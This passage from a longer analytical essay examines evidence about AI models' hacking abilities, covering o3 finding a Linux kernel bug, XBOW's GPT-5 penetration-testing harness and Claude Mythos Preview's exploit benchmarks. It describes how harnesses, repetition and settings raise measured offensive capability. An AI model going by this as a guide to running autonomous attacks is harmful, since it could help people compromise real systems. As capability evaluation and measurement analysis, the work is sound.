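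The counts are too small to establish the two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7 that Heelan reported for o3. If both models had the same success rate, a gap at least as large as o3's 8 successes against Sonnet 3.7's 3 would still appear about 21% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small counts). The same test gives 25% for Sonnet 3.7's 3 against Sonnet 3.5's 0, and 0.7% for o3's 8 against Sonnet 3.5's 0, so only the last gap is hard to explain by chance. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 8% and 3% would require more than 300 runs of each model.

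With ten runs each, the comparison would be close to useless. Suppose o3's true rate of finding the bug is 8% and Sonnet 3.7's is 3%. In 32% of such tests, neither model would find the bug. In another 11%, only Sonnet 3.7 would find it, and the tester would conclude that only the weaker model was able to.

Heelan also found that Sonnet 3.7's reports read like a stream of thought, while o3's read like a finished bug report. A Hacker News reader suspected that Heelan had not switched on Sonnet's separate thinking mode, in which case it would have had to mix its reasoning with its answer. If so, part of the gap between 8 and 3 comes from elicitation. Glazunov and Brand's first principle for a fair test was to give the model room to reason.

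### Findings that come and go

Later studies with larger harnesses also found that identical scans give different results. *The History Is the Detector* (2026), a paper on a scanner that draws on past security fixes, reports ten identical runs on Pillow, an image-processing library. Together the runs produced 302 different findings, which were the scanner's reports rather than confirmed vulnerabilities. A typical run produced 55.3% of them, and five runs together produced 85.7%. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave the same results in all three runs, although Gemini came close.

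The differences remained when Galea Curmi and Wilde compared only confirmed vulnerabilities. On their benchmark, an average run found between about 68% and 91% of the confirmed vulnerabilities that the same model found over two runs.

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) gives some support for using repetition as a filter and keeping only the reports that recur across runs. Snyk ran each task five times and compared the models' findings with those of its own scanner. Of the 158 findings that matched the scanner's, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that did not match, only 22 appeared in all five, and 80 appeared in just one. However, Snyk sells the scanner, and an unmatched report could be a real flaw that the scanner missed.

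This filter, which keeps only frequent reports, would have discarded both of the bugs Heelan studied, since o3 reported the known one in 8% of runs at best and the new one apparently once. Repetition across runs is a reasonable sign that a report is true when the flaw is easy for the model to find, but a true report of a flaw at the edge of its ability can be as rare as any particular false one.

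### What OpenAI had reported about o3

Five weeks before Heelan's post, OpenAI (2025) published the system card for o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. OpenAI concluded that neither reached "High" for hacking capability, the rating below "Critical", because they did not do well enough on professional-level capture-the-flag tasks and could not complete its cyber ranges without being given part of the solution as code.

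o3's capture-the-flag scores were fairly high. OpenAI ran each of more than 100 public puzzles 16 times and reported pass@12. o3 solved 89% of the tasks at high-school level, 68% at college level and 59% at professional level. OpenAI attributed the improvement over its earlier reasoning models to better use of tools and of long runs. Heelan's set-up required neither, so these scores were a weak guide to how well o3 would read a large piece of kernel code in one go.

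The cyber ranges were even less like Heelan's test. In the harder one, the model had to get through the simulated network of a small online shop to reach sensitive data. OpenAI ran it 30 times in each of three configurations, and o3 failed every run both unaided and with hints. Thirty failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to about 10%, which is above o3's rate on Heelan's known bug. But bad luck probably doesn't explain the failures, because OpenAI also tracked intermediate steps and found that the unaided models did not get very far.

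In a third set of tests, run by Irregular (then called Pattern Labs), o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The company reported that the models would find a key piece of information and then ignore it. That is a serious weakness in an attack with many steps, but it matters much less when the task is only to read some code and write one report. The company judged that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

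So Heelan's discovery does not contradict the system card. OpenAI had not reported any test in which o3 searched real software for unknown vulnerabilities, and it called its results a lower bound, as it later did for Astra. This caveat was correct but too general for readers to know what to expect.

More attempts on the same tests would not have filled this gap. Even a test much like Heelan's, with twelve attempts on the same 12,000 lines, would probably have missed the result. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes estimating how likely each test query is to produce a rare behaviour, then extrapolating from the highest estimates to a much larger number of queries. The paper tried this for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. But the method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, and 12,000 lines of kernel code do not much resemble a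 hacking puzzle.

### How the three explanations fare

o3 made this discovery without a clever harness. Heelan also gave both Sonnet models the same code and instructions on the known bug, so better tools do not explain o3's lead over them. Other parts of elicitation did matter. Cutting the input from 12,000 lines to 3,300 raised o3's success rate on the known bug from 1% to 8%, a gap that would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time. Choosing the code well therefore had a larger estimated effect than the estimated difference between o3 and Sonnet 3.7, though both estimates are rough. The number of attempts mattered at least as much, since ten runs would most likely have found nothing.

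The evidence for a capability surprise is weak. o3 was very probably better at this than Sonnet 3.5, but Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 are both Anthropic models, and Heelan did not report running OpenAI's own earlier reasoning models. Nor did he report giving the 12,000 lines to any older model, so his post doesn't show whether Sonnet 3.7 would have found the new bug in a few hundred tries. However, the system card reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that o3's general ability to work autonomously exceeded projections from earlier trends. That forecast was METR's rather than OpenAI's, and it did not concern vulnerabilities. The finding was also available on the day o3 was released.

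Selective reporting is a poor explanation for this result. Heelan gave the number of runs, the misses and the false alarms, said that performance fell with more code, and published his prompts. He had not chosen the new bug as a target in advance. Some selection remains, as in almost any such post. He had found several bugs in ksmbd but reported o3's performance on only one, leaving the rest for a later post. Any researchers who ran o3 a hundred times on other code and found nothing also had much less reason to write about it. The post is therefore good evidence of what o3 did on ksmbd, but it doesn't tell us much about how often the same approach would work elsewhere.

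### Whether a search with so much noise counts

Many readers thought that a search producing about fifty useless reports for every true one showed very little. *Needles and haystacks*, a 2026 post by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, makes the general point that finding a vulnerability means little until one knows how many false alarms came with it and how far the technique generalises. A commenter on Heelan's post added that the discovery was no surprise, because the new bug was closely related to the one he was testing for. The objection is fair, since Heelan had pointed o3 at code with a known use-after-free and told it to look for that type of flaw.

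Heelan replied that he treats a language model like a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of inputs to see what breaks. Most of those inputs are useless, but that is acceptable because a machine checks the results. He argued that with a reliable way to verify a model's reports, it would not matter if 99% of them were nonsense.

He did not have one in May 2025. He read the reports himself, and admitted that with so many false ones he might not have studied each closely enough to notice o3's better fix. Checking them may still have been worthwhile. If a false report takes ten minutes to dismiss (an invented figure), fifty of them take about a working day, which is little time for finding a flaw in the Linux kernel that an attacker could reach over a network. Heelan had already been auditing that code by hand and had missed the bug, which weakens the objection that he would have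 found it anyway by spending that day reading the code.

Automatic checking was possible in principle. Another reader on Hacker News suggested letting an agent send inputs to an unmodified kernel until a memory-error detector raised an alarm. This bug would have been hard to confirm that way, because it depends on the exact timing of two connections, and a correct report might not produce an error on the first try. Tools could also have reduced the number of false reports. Lbath and colleagues rate a system "below the bar" when most of its reports are wrong, which is where o3 falls on Heelan's figures. They date a result from an agent called RepoAudit to the same month, and maintainers confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs it reported. The targets were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that models of the time could do better than a precision of 22%.

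Eight months later, Heelan tried a task with the reliable check he had lacked. He built agents on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and had them write exploits for a zero-day flaw in QuickJS, a small program for running JavaScript. Software checked whether each exploit did something that QuickJS should never allow. The agents produced more than 40 working exploits across six scenarios, and GPT-5.2 solved all six. Heelan supplied the flaw, though, and QuickJS is far simpler than the JavaScript engine in a browser like Chrome.

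The experience left Heelan dissatisfied with how developers test their models. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) argued that puzzles and old vulnerabilities are weak evidence of whether a model can find and exploit zero-days in difficult targets. He asked developers to use billions of tokens on real targets, such as the Linux kernel and Firefox, and to publish how many tokens they used and how many exploits the models produced, even if there were none. That result would still be informative, because a thousand independent failures on the same target would suggest a success rate per run below about 0.3%.

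## GPT-5 and XBOW: a modest official assessment and a doubled hit rate

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and reported that it was about as good at hacking as o3. Eight days later XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing (authorised attacks on a customer's systems to find their weak points), announced that GPT-5 had roughly doubled the performance of its product. XBOW ran GPT-5 in a harness it had been developing for more than a year, whereas Heelan had given o3 almost no harness.

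### What OpenAI and Irregular measured

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports hacking results for the main reasoning version of the model and the smaller GPT-5 mini. The capture-the-flag test had the same form as o3's, but OpenAI had since replaced the easiest puzzles with harder, more recent ones. Neither version of GPT-5 appeared to improve on earlier models, and o3 kept the highest score on the professional-level puzzles.

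OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on five cyber ranges, four easier and one harder, with 30 runs on each. GPT-5 solved none of them without hints, but when given a rough plan of the attack, it occasionally solved two of the easier ones, slightly more often than o3 did. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 did not reach its "High" threshold. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

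OpenAI warned that the capture-the-flag scores were probably lower bounds, because "additional scaffolding or improved capability elicitation could substantially increase observed performance". It had attached a similar caveat to o3. The cyber range results gave a more specific sign that GPT-5 could do better, because GPT-5 mini outperformed the full model. GPT-5 mini solved one of the easier ranges in 2 of 30 runs without hints, and with hints it became the first model to solve the harder one. OpenAI said this was likely because the full model typically made shorter attempts. If so, the full model's score partly reflected how soon it stopped, which a harness can change.

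Irregular tested GPT-5 on 36 challenges of its own, with up to 50 turns per attempt. GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It completed several challenges that o3 had failed, including a session-hijacking attack on a simulated network, and did better than o3 on the challenges that both could solve. Irregular still thought GPT-5 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* reports better planning than in earlier models, but also runs in which GPT-5 identified the right approach and then failed to pursue it.

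So on release day, the document in which OpenAI reported no improvement on its own tests also contained evidence that GPT-5 was a better hacker than o3. XBOW's announcement mentions only OpenAI's tests.

### How XBOW's harness works

XBOW's harness divides a penetration test among many agents. A coordinator surveys the target, keeps track of what the agents have learned and decides which leads to follow. It gives each "solver" agent one part of a website and one type of vulnerability to look for. *Agents Built From Alloys* (Ziegler, 2025) describes the solver's loop. The model chooses an action, such as a terminal command, a Python script or one of XBOW's own security tools. The harness carries it out and shows the model the result, and the model chooses again. XBOW usually stops after 80 steps and starts a fresh solver, because by then the old one has accumulated too many false assumptions.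 Separate programs check each exploit before XBOW reports it. This set-up follows all five principles that Glazunov and Brand proposed in Project Naptime.

To compare models, XBOW runs the solver on an internal benchmark drawn from open-source software. In July 2025 its best set-up mixed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Ziegler calls an alloy. The harness picked one of the two at random for each step of a single conversation, and each model treated the other's messages as its own. Mixing them raised the success rate without any new model. According to Kellogg's (2025) text description of XBOW's progress chart, posted on Bluesky, Sonnet 4 alone solved about 45% of the benchmark and the mixture about 55%.

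### What changed with GPT-5

De Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, report what happened when they replaced the mixture with GPT-5.

| Measure | Sonnet and Gemini mixture | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal benchmark | 55% | 79% |
| Share of the other set-up's vulnerabilities found in a single run | 23% | 70% |
| Median steps to a working exploit | 24 | 17 |
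| False reports in tests for file-reading flaws | 18% | 0% |
| Live targets breached in the same time | baseline | nearly twice as many |

The 70% and the 23% describe the same overlap only if both lists of vulnerabilities came from single runs. In that case, GPT-5 must have found about three times as many vulnerabilities (0.70 divided by 0.23), but De Moor and Ziegler do not give the totals. They also do not report how many of its own discoveries each set-up would find again, which would be a useful control. Identical scans can give quite different results, as they did for the Pillow library, so part of the shortfall from 100% is chance. But chance affects both set-ups and probably doesn't explain such a lopsided result.

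The fall in median steps from 24 to 17 is harder to interpret, because GPT-5 often packed a long series of commands into a single step. It may have done as much work in fewer steps. A limit of 80 steps also allows more total work from a model that does more in each step.

XBOW ran the live test on real systems listed on HackerOne, where companies invite outsiders to look for vulnerabilities. It had demonstrated the old set-up at a conference and repeated the run with GPT-5 a week later. The time limit was very short compared with a full penetration test, so speed mattered a lot, and the gap between the two set-ups might shrink if both had several days.

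XBOW could also have closed more than half of the benchmark gap between 55% and 79% by running its old mixture twice. In Ziegler's data from July, two independent runs of the mixture together solved 68.8% of the tasks. De Moor and Ziegler did not publish a figure for two runs of GPT-5, which would presumably also be higher than for one run.

### The model and the harness in a two-by-two table

XBOW changed the model but kept the same harness, so the harness alone can't explain the rise from 55% to 79%. OpenAI had found no such rise when it compared GPT-5 with o3 in its own harness.

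| Model | OpenAI's tests | XBOW's harness and benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | o3: no cyber range solved without hints | o3: no published score. Sonnet and Gemini mixture: 55% |
| GPT-5 | About the same as o3 | 79% |

De Moor and Ziegler's experiment does not establish their claim that XBOW's platform unlocked abilities that isolated tests did not reveal. To measure what the platform adds, XBOW would have to run GPT-5 on the same benchmark without it, and the post gives no such result. Comparing OpenAI's scores with XBOW's does not isolate the platform's effect either, because both the tasks and the harness differ. XBOW tests attacks on websites, which were only one of five categories in OpenAI's capture-the-flag set, and GPT-5 may have improved more in that category than in the other four.

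The most important missing figure is o3's score in XBOW's harness. If o3 had also reached about 79%, OpenAI would have been right that the two models were equally good, but its tests would have underestimated both. If o3 had scored 40%, GPT-5 would have been a large advance that OpenAI's comparison failed to detect. De Moor and Ziegler say they had little success with o3, which suggests a low score, but they give no number. Kellogg's description of the chart does not include o3 either.

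The chart does include Anthropic's Opus 4.1, which scored just under 60% on its own, so GPT-5 was well ahead of another recent model as well as the mixture. But according to a note on the chart, GPT-5 ran at its high reasoning setting, and XBOW does not say whether the other models had a comparable setting. Kellogg read GPT-5's score on the chart as about 85%, while XBOW's text gives 79%, so these readings are approximate.

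"Hidden hacking power", the phrase in XBOW's title, and "elicitation gap" can both describe this case. GPT-5 did better than several older models in the same harness, which is consistent with a new ability. It also appears to have done far better in XBOW's harness than OpenAI's results suggested, which is consistent with poor elicitation by OpenAI. Both terms describe a gain that appears only when the newer model has the better harness.

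Separating these explanations would require running o3 and GPT-5 on the same tasks, with the same budget, in both a plain harness and XBOW's. If both models gained equally from XBOW's harness, that would indicate an ordinary elicitation gap. If GPT-5 was already well ahead in the plain harness, its ability was visible without XBOW's harness, and OpenAI had used the wrong tasks or the wrong measure. If GPT-5 pulled ahead only in XBOW's harness, the gain would depend on both the model and the harness. Even then, we would need to know what OpenAI had expected before calling the result a capability surprise.

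### Why OpenAI's tests could have missed a real gain

De Moor and Ziegler offer several guesses about what made GPT-5 better, but say it is too early to be sure. They infer that it must have much more general security knowledge than OpenAI's tests brought out. They also think it reasons in a way that suits the work. Looking for a vulnerability is mostly exploration, but early reasoning models tried to solve the problem by reasoning alone. DeepSeek R1, for example, spent many minutes reasoning that a flaw existed before it sent the website a single request. GPT-5 gathered information first and planned for what it might find. Their third guess is its ability to write long series of commands without mistakes, when most other models did not attempt them.

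The last two guesses concern how efficiently a model works, so they would help explain why OpenAI saw no difference. OpenAI's main measure, pass@12, is poor at detecting gains in efficiency or consistency. Suppose that o3 solves a task in 20% of attempts and GPT-5 in 40%. Over 12 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 93% for o3 and 99.8% for GPT-5. A model could therefore become much more reliable on tasks of middling difficulty with hardly any change in its pass@12 score. De Moor and Ziegler report a gain partly of this kind, saying that GPT-5 found vulnerabilities more consistently but also found more elusive ones.

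OpenAI later added a test that would detect greater consistency. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model released in November 2025, the company reported pass@1 on a benchmark of real flaws in web applications to measure how reliably the model found them.

The same model provides the best evidence that a plain test can hide an advance. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to summarise its work whenever its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) filled up and then carry on, a technique called compaction. OpenAI let it fill up to ten windows in a single attempt. On professional-level capture-the-flag tasks it scored 76%, compared with 27% for GPT-5 three months earlier, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). It also passed the four cyber ranges on which OpenAI reports a result for both models, all of which GPT-5 failed.

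Irregular also tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, without time to make full use of compaction, and found the model similar to GPT-5 or slightly worse. Irregular had by then enlarged its test to 41 challenges. GPT-5 solved 29, including one of the 6 hard ones, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 26. Irregular's tasks differed from OpenAI's, so the harness may not fully explain the difference in results. But OpenAI named the ability to sustain long tasks as a primary cause of its own results, and its internal safety group recommended making sure that outside testers can sufficiently elicit a model's abilities.

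### GPT-5 in other people's harnesses

Later tests by other researchers, outside XBOW's platform, make GPT-5's hacking ability look much less hidden. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 104 challenges that XBOW had made public. With Codex, OpenAI's ordinary coding agent, GPT-5 solved an average of 67.3% per pass. MAPTA, a specialised hacking harness that also uses GPT-5, has a published score of 76.9%, about 10 percentage points higher. Two passes with plain Codex closed that gap, solving 77.9% between them.

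The choice of general coding agent mattered more. GPT-5 averaged 53% in OpenCode and 50% in Pi, two other such agents, under the same spending limit. Codex ran longer and stopped later on challenges it was failing. Adding security instructions to Codex reduced the number of challenges solved on each pass from 70 to between 58 and 68.

These results don't fill the gap in XBOW's comparison, because Dhakal and colleagues did not test o3. They also took MAPTA's score from its developers instead of running MAPTA themselves. The challenges had been public since at least 2024, so GPT-5's training data may have included discussions of them. The version of Codex they used dates from 2026. The results do show that GPT-5 can do well on this kind of task without a security platform.

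GPT-5 also did well in contests with newly written puzzles. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) pasted the puzzles into ChatGPT or gave them to Codex, with no special harness. GPT-5 came 25th of 368 active teams at one of the year's most highly rated contests and finished in about the top tenth at two others. For the three puzzles they describe in detail, they used GPT-5 Pro, which does more computing in parallel and is not included in OpenAI's published hacking results. A person also had to copy error messages back to ChatGPT when its first answer failed. Again, they did not compare GPT-5 with o3, which might have placed well too.

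A single setting can change how GPT-5 compares with other models. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can reproduce known memory errors in real software from a description and the code. GPT-5 succeeded on 7.7% of the tasks with extended reasoning off and 22.0% with it on. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.9% without extended reasoning and gained only slightly from it, so a tester who left the setting off would have ranked GPT-5 far below Sonnet 4. Wang and colleagues also searched 431 open-source projects for new flaws. Using the same harness, GPT-5 found 22 zero-days and OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 found 7. That is a clear gain, but GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model and is a much weaker baseline than o3.

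The result that fits least well with XBOW's comes from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI agents and ten human professionals on a real university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers scored each participant on the difficulty and severity of the vulnerabilities found. Their own harness, ARTEMIS, has a supervisor that creates specialised agents and a separate stage that checks reports. They ran it once with GPT-5 alone and once with a mixture of older models, in which o3 was one of five supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 did most of the detailed work. They also tested CyAgent, a simpler harness from an existing benchmark.

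| Model | CyAgent | ARTEMIS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.4 | 53.2 |
| Older models | 23.6 (Sonnet 4 alone) | 95.2 (mixture) |

GPT-5 scored 38.6 in Codex and nearly three times that in ARTEMIS. But the older models scored higher than GPT-5 in both harnesses, the reverse of XBOW's result. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap in ARTEMIS to the strength of the models. Other causes are possible. The older models ran there as a mixture, and XBOW had found that a mixture can beat each of its members. The mixture also cost about $944 to run, against $291 for GPT-5. Each was run only once, so a repeat could come out differently. Still, XBOW's result does not show that GPT-5 is generally better than the older models, even in a capable harness.

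Lin and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on Cybench, a standard set of capture-the-flag tasks. It solved 45.9% of them in CyAgent and 48.6% in ARTEMIS, a difference they attribute to chance. A developer that tested both harnesses only on capture-the-flag tasks would have concluded that ARTEMIS, the better one, added nothing. Refusals can also distort results. MAPTA with GPT-5 scores well on XBOW's public challenges, but it found nothing on the university network because it refused the task. ARTEMIS met no refusal with the same model.

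### XBOW's interest, and the comparison with GPT-5.5

XBOW had a commercial reason to publish the GPT-5 result and to credit its platform, which it sells. A customer who thinks GPT-5 is nearly as good in a free coding agent has less reason to buy the platform. XBOW's benchmark is private, and the post gives neither the number of tasks nor the number of runs, so outsiders can't check the 79%. XBOW also published somewhat selectively, giving GPT-5's success its own post and o3's disappointing result half a sentence.

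Two details count in XBOW's favour. It had published the 55% three weeks before GPT-5 came out, so it could not have picked a weak baseline afterwards. De Moor and Ziegler also report that GPT-5 sometimes produced false exploits that XBOW's checker accepted. This happened in tests for cross-site scripting, a type of flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser.

In April 2026 XBOW compared GPT-5 with GPT-5.5, a much newer OpenAI model. Ziegler (2026), in *GPT-5.5*, reports the share of known vulnerabilities that each model missed in old versions of open-source applications. GPT-5 missed 40%, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 missed 18% and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. GPT-5.5 did better without the applications' source code than GPT-5 did with it. With the code, GPT-5.5 scored so high that Ziegler considered that version of the benchmark dead. These figures are not on the same scale as the earlier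 ones, because a model that solves 79% of a benchmark misses 21%, not 40%. XBOW must have changed the tasks or the way it counts.

XBOW is less independent here, because OpenAI had given it early access to GPT-5.5 and by June it was selling the model as part of its product. In *GPT-5.5 and XBOW*, Ford (2026) announces that the product includes the model, remarks that a model's capability is "never the whole story", and lists what the platform adds. XBOW had also tested Claude Mythos Preview, and called GPT-5.5 more efficient at finding vulnerabilities.

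But in this case an outside comparison found a similar improvement. In plain Codex, Dhakal and colleagues found that the share of challenges left unsolved fell by a factor of about four, from 32.7% with GPT-5 to 7.7% with GPT-5.5. XBOW's miss rate also fell by a factor of four. The close match is partly luck, since the tasks were different and GPT-5.5 had a higher spending limit in Codex. But even counting only the successes that cost no more than GPT-5's limit of $0.75, GPT-5.5 solved 89 of the 104 challenges, compared with 70 for GPT-5, so a developer would not have needed XBOW's harness to detect the improvement.

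## Claude Mythos Preview: a jump reported by its own developer

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but chose not to release it publicly, largely because of its hacking skills. Instead, it gave selected companies and open-source developers access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in important software first.

Anthropic itself reported Mythos Preview's jump in capability before any general release, whereas with o3 and GPT-5, outsiders reported more than OpenAI's tests had led people to expect. Anthropic also had the older models, the harness and the earlier results needed for a proper comparison, so this case is the clearest test of whether a capability surprise took place.

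Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the model's hacking skills to general improvements rather than explicit training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives this explanation some support. Anthropic combines hundreds of benchmarks into a single score for general capability. In the period leading up to Mythos Preview, that score rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic placed the break in the trend. General capability and hacking skill therefore jumped together, though this doesn't show that one caused the other. The estimate is rough because few benchmarks were hard enough to place the new model precisely.

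### What Anthropic had written a month earlier

On 6 March 2026 Anthropic published an account of its work with Mozilla, in which Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, then tested whether the model could also exploit what it had found. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced a working exploit in two cases. They concluded that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them", but that this gap was unlikely to last very long at the current rate of progress.

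The companion post, *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (2026), reports about 350 attempts and says that five other Claude models had failed the same test. It describes the success as an early warning sign and the result as a lower bound on what Opus 4.6 could do.

This prediction seemed to come true within a month, but it is poor evidence of what Anthropic expected beforehand. According to the system card, Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, ten days before the posts appeared. Neither post mentions this. Ben Asher and Lucas both worked on the later Mythos report, so they may already have known something about the new model. The prediction was also vague, since a gap that won't last "very long" could close in a month or a year, and the posts don't say how good at exploitation the next model would be.

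Anthropic had publicly expected a change in this direction, but no published forecast shows that it expected one so large so soon. Before giving staff the early version, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. Carlini and colleagues say they made their findings in the month before the announcement. Anthropic therefore found the hacking skills in time to restrict the release, but did much of the testing after its own staff had begun using the model.

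### Firefox and the open-source projects

Anthropic used the same simple harness as in its earlier searches for flaws. It put the target program and its source code in an isolated container, started Claude Code, and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model could read the code, run the program and use a debugger. Each run started from a different file, and runs on the files that the model had rated most likely to contain flaws came first. A final copy of the model then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

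Anthropic turned its March Firefox experiment into a fixed test. The model was given crashes that Opus 4.6 had found, sorted into 50 categories, and made five attempts at each category, 250 in all. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. If both counts come from those 250 attempts, it produced working exploits 72% of the time, compared with about 0.6% for Opus 4.6 in March. The change in set-up can't explain the gap, because Opus 4.6 also did far worse than Mythos Preview on the fixed test.

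However, nearly all the successful runs used the same two flaws, so the 181 exploits are good evidence that Mythos Preview exploits flaws reliably, but weaker evidence that it can exploit many different ones. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Over both versions of the test, it exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. That is a much smaller increase than the rise in the success rate, which was more than a hundredfold. The test also left out the browser's process sandbox, which limits the damage a hijacked page can do, so none of these exploits would have taken over a real user's computer by itself.

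Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better after Anthropic removed the two best flaws from the test. Anthropic inferred from a few transcripts that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised these flaws as promising and spent its effort on them without success, but explored more widely when they were gone. Its low score on the original test therefore partly reflected a bad choice of target.

The comparison on roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source projects covers far more code. Anthropic graded the crashes on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at levels 1 and 2, and one crash at level 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2 and a handful at levels 3 and 4, and it reached level 5 on ten targets.

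If two models were equally likely to reach level 5, a ten-to-none split would occur about 0.2% of the time. But ten successes in 7,000 runs is a rate of about 0.14%, so a test on a few hundred entry points would probably have produced none.

### Two benchmarks built for harder exploits

In May 2026 two new benchmarks made it possible to compare Mythos Preview with other companies' models. The first, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), is a set of 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that OpenAI later used to test Astra. Lee and Brumley gave every model the same harness and a limit of 300 turns, each made up of one round of thinking and one use of a tool, and kept V8's normal defences on. Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 flaws to run its own code. No publicly available model did this with any of the flaws in the same set-up, though GPT-5.5 did it with one when run in OpenAI's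 harness.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's total rose to 21 when they added runs in which the harness encouraged the model to keep going or warned it to finish. This gain is small compared with the gap between models. Anthropic, which sells Mythos Preview, ran the Claude trials itself but gave the transcripts to the benchmark's makers, who checked the results.

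*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a much larger set of 898 flaws from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received an input that triggers it and had two hours, in its developer's recommended harness, to turn that input into an exploit that retrieves a secret. The main results exclude successes that relied on a different flaw. Wang and colleagues first ran the tasks with several standard defences off, then repeated the solved ones with those defences on.

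| Model | Exploits using the intended flaw | Secrets retrieved through any flaw | Exploits with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |

The main score rose more than tenfold from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, but about threefold from the best earlier model in the table, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 54. Part of Anthropic's apparent jump was therefore catching up with a competitor. With the defences on, the rise over GPT-5.4 was fifteenfold, though GPT-5.4 had produced only three exploits.

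How Mythos Preview compares with GPT-5.5 depends on the measure. Mythos Preview produced more than twice as many exploits with defences on, but the two retrieved similar numbers of secrets when any route counted. On the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 led 22 to 12.

The ExploitGym comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the model. Cheng and colleagues describe the prompts as identical, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions. Instructions can matter a great deal, as Gemini 1.5 Flash's results in Naptime showed. But they are unlikely to account for a tenfold gain here, especially since ExploitBench found a similarly wide gap using the same harness for every model.

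When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit to six hours for the two Claude models, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, at roughly 15 exploits, while Mythos Preview was still adding new ones well after two hours. More time in this harness would therefore not have revealed the same ability in Opus 4.6, though better tools or human help might have raised its score. Carlini and colleagues mention that an outside company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system with human guidance, which Mythos Preview did not need.

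### The cost of a search and the choice of examples

One of the most widely reported discoveries was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw would let an attacker crash a machine over the network. Carlini and colleagues found it in about a thousand runs, which together cost less than $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found it cost under $50, but they point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

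The average cost was less than $20 per run. If "several dozen" means about 40, each finding cost about $500, although the findings include both minor and serious flaws. The formula for repeated attempts doesn't apply exactly, because the thousand runs started from different files rather than repeating the same task. Carlini and colleagues don't report running the same search with Opus 4.6, so the OpenBSD result alone doesn't show whether the finding came from a better model or a larger search.

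The published discoveries are clearly selected. Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, and Anthropic withheld details of the rest to protect users. For some of these, it released cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a document, which it can later use to prove that the document existed when the hash was released. A hash doesn't show that the document describes a real flaw, so in April readers had to take most of the claims on trust.

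Anthropic did report important failures. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview had found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's other defences prevented it from exploiting any of them. Its only successful attacks on the kernel required an existing account on the machine. It also found a memory flaw in a program that isolates cloud customers' virtual machines from each other, but failed to turn it into a working exploit.

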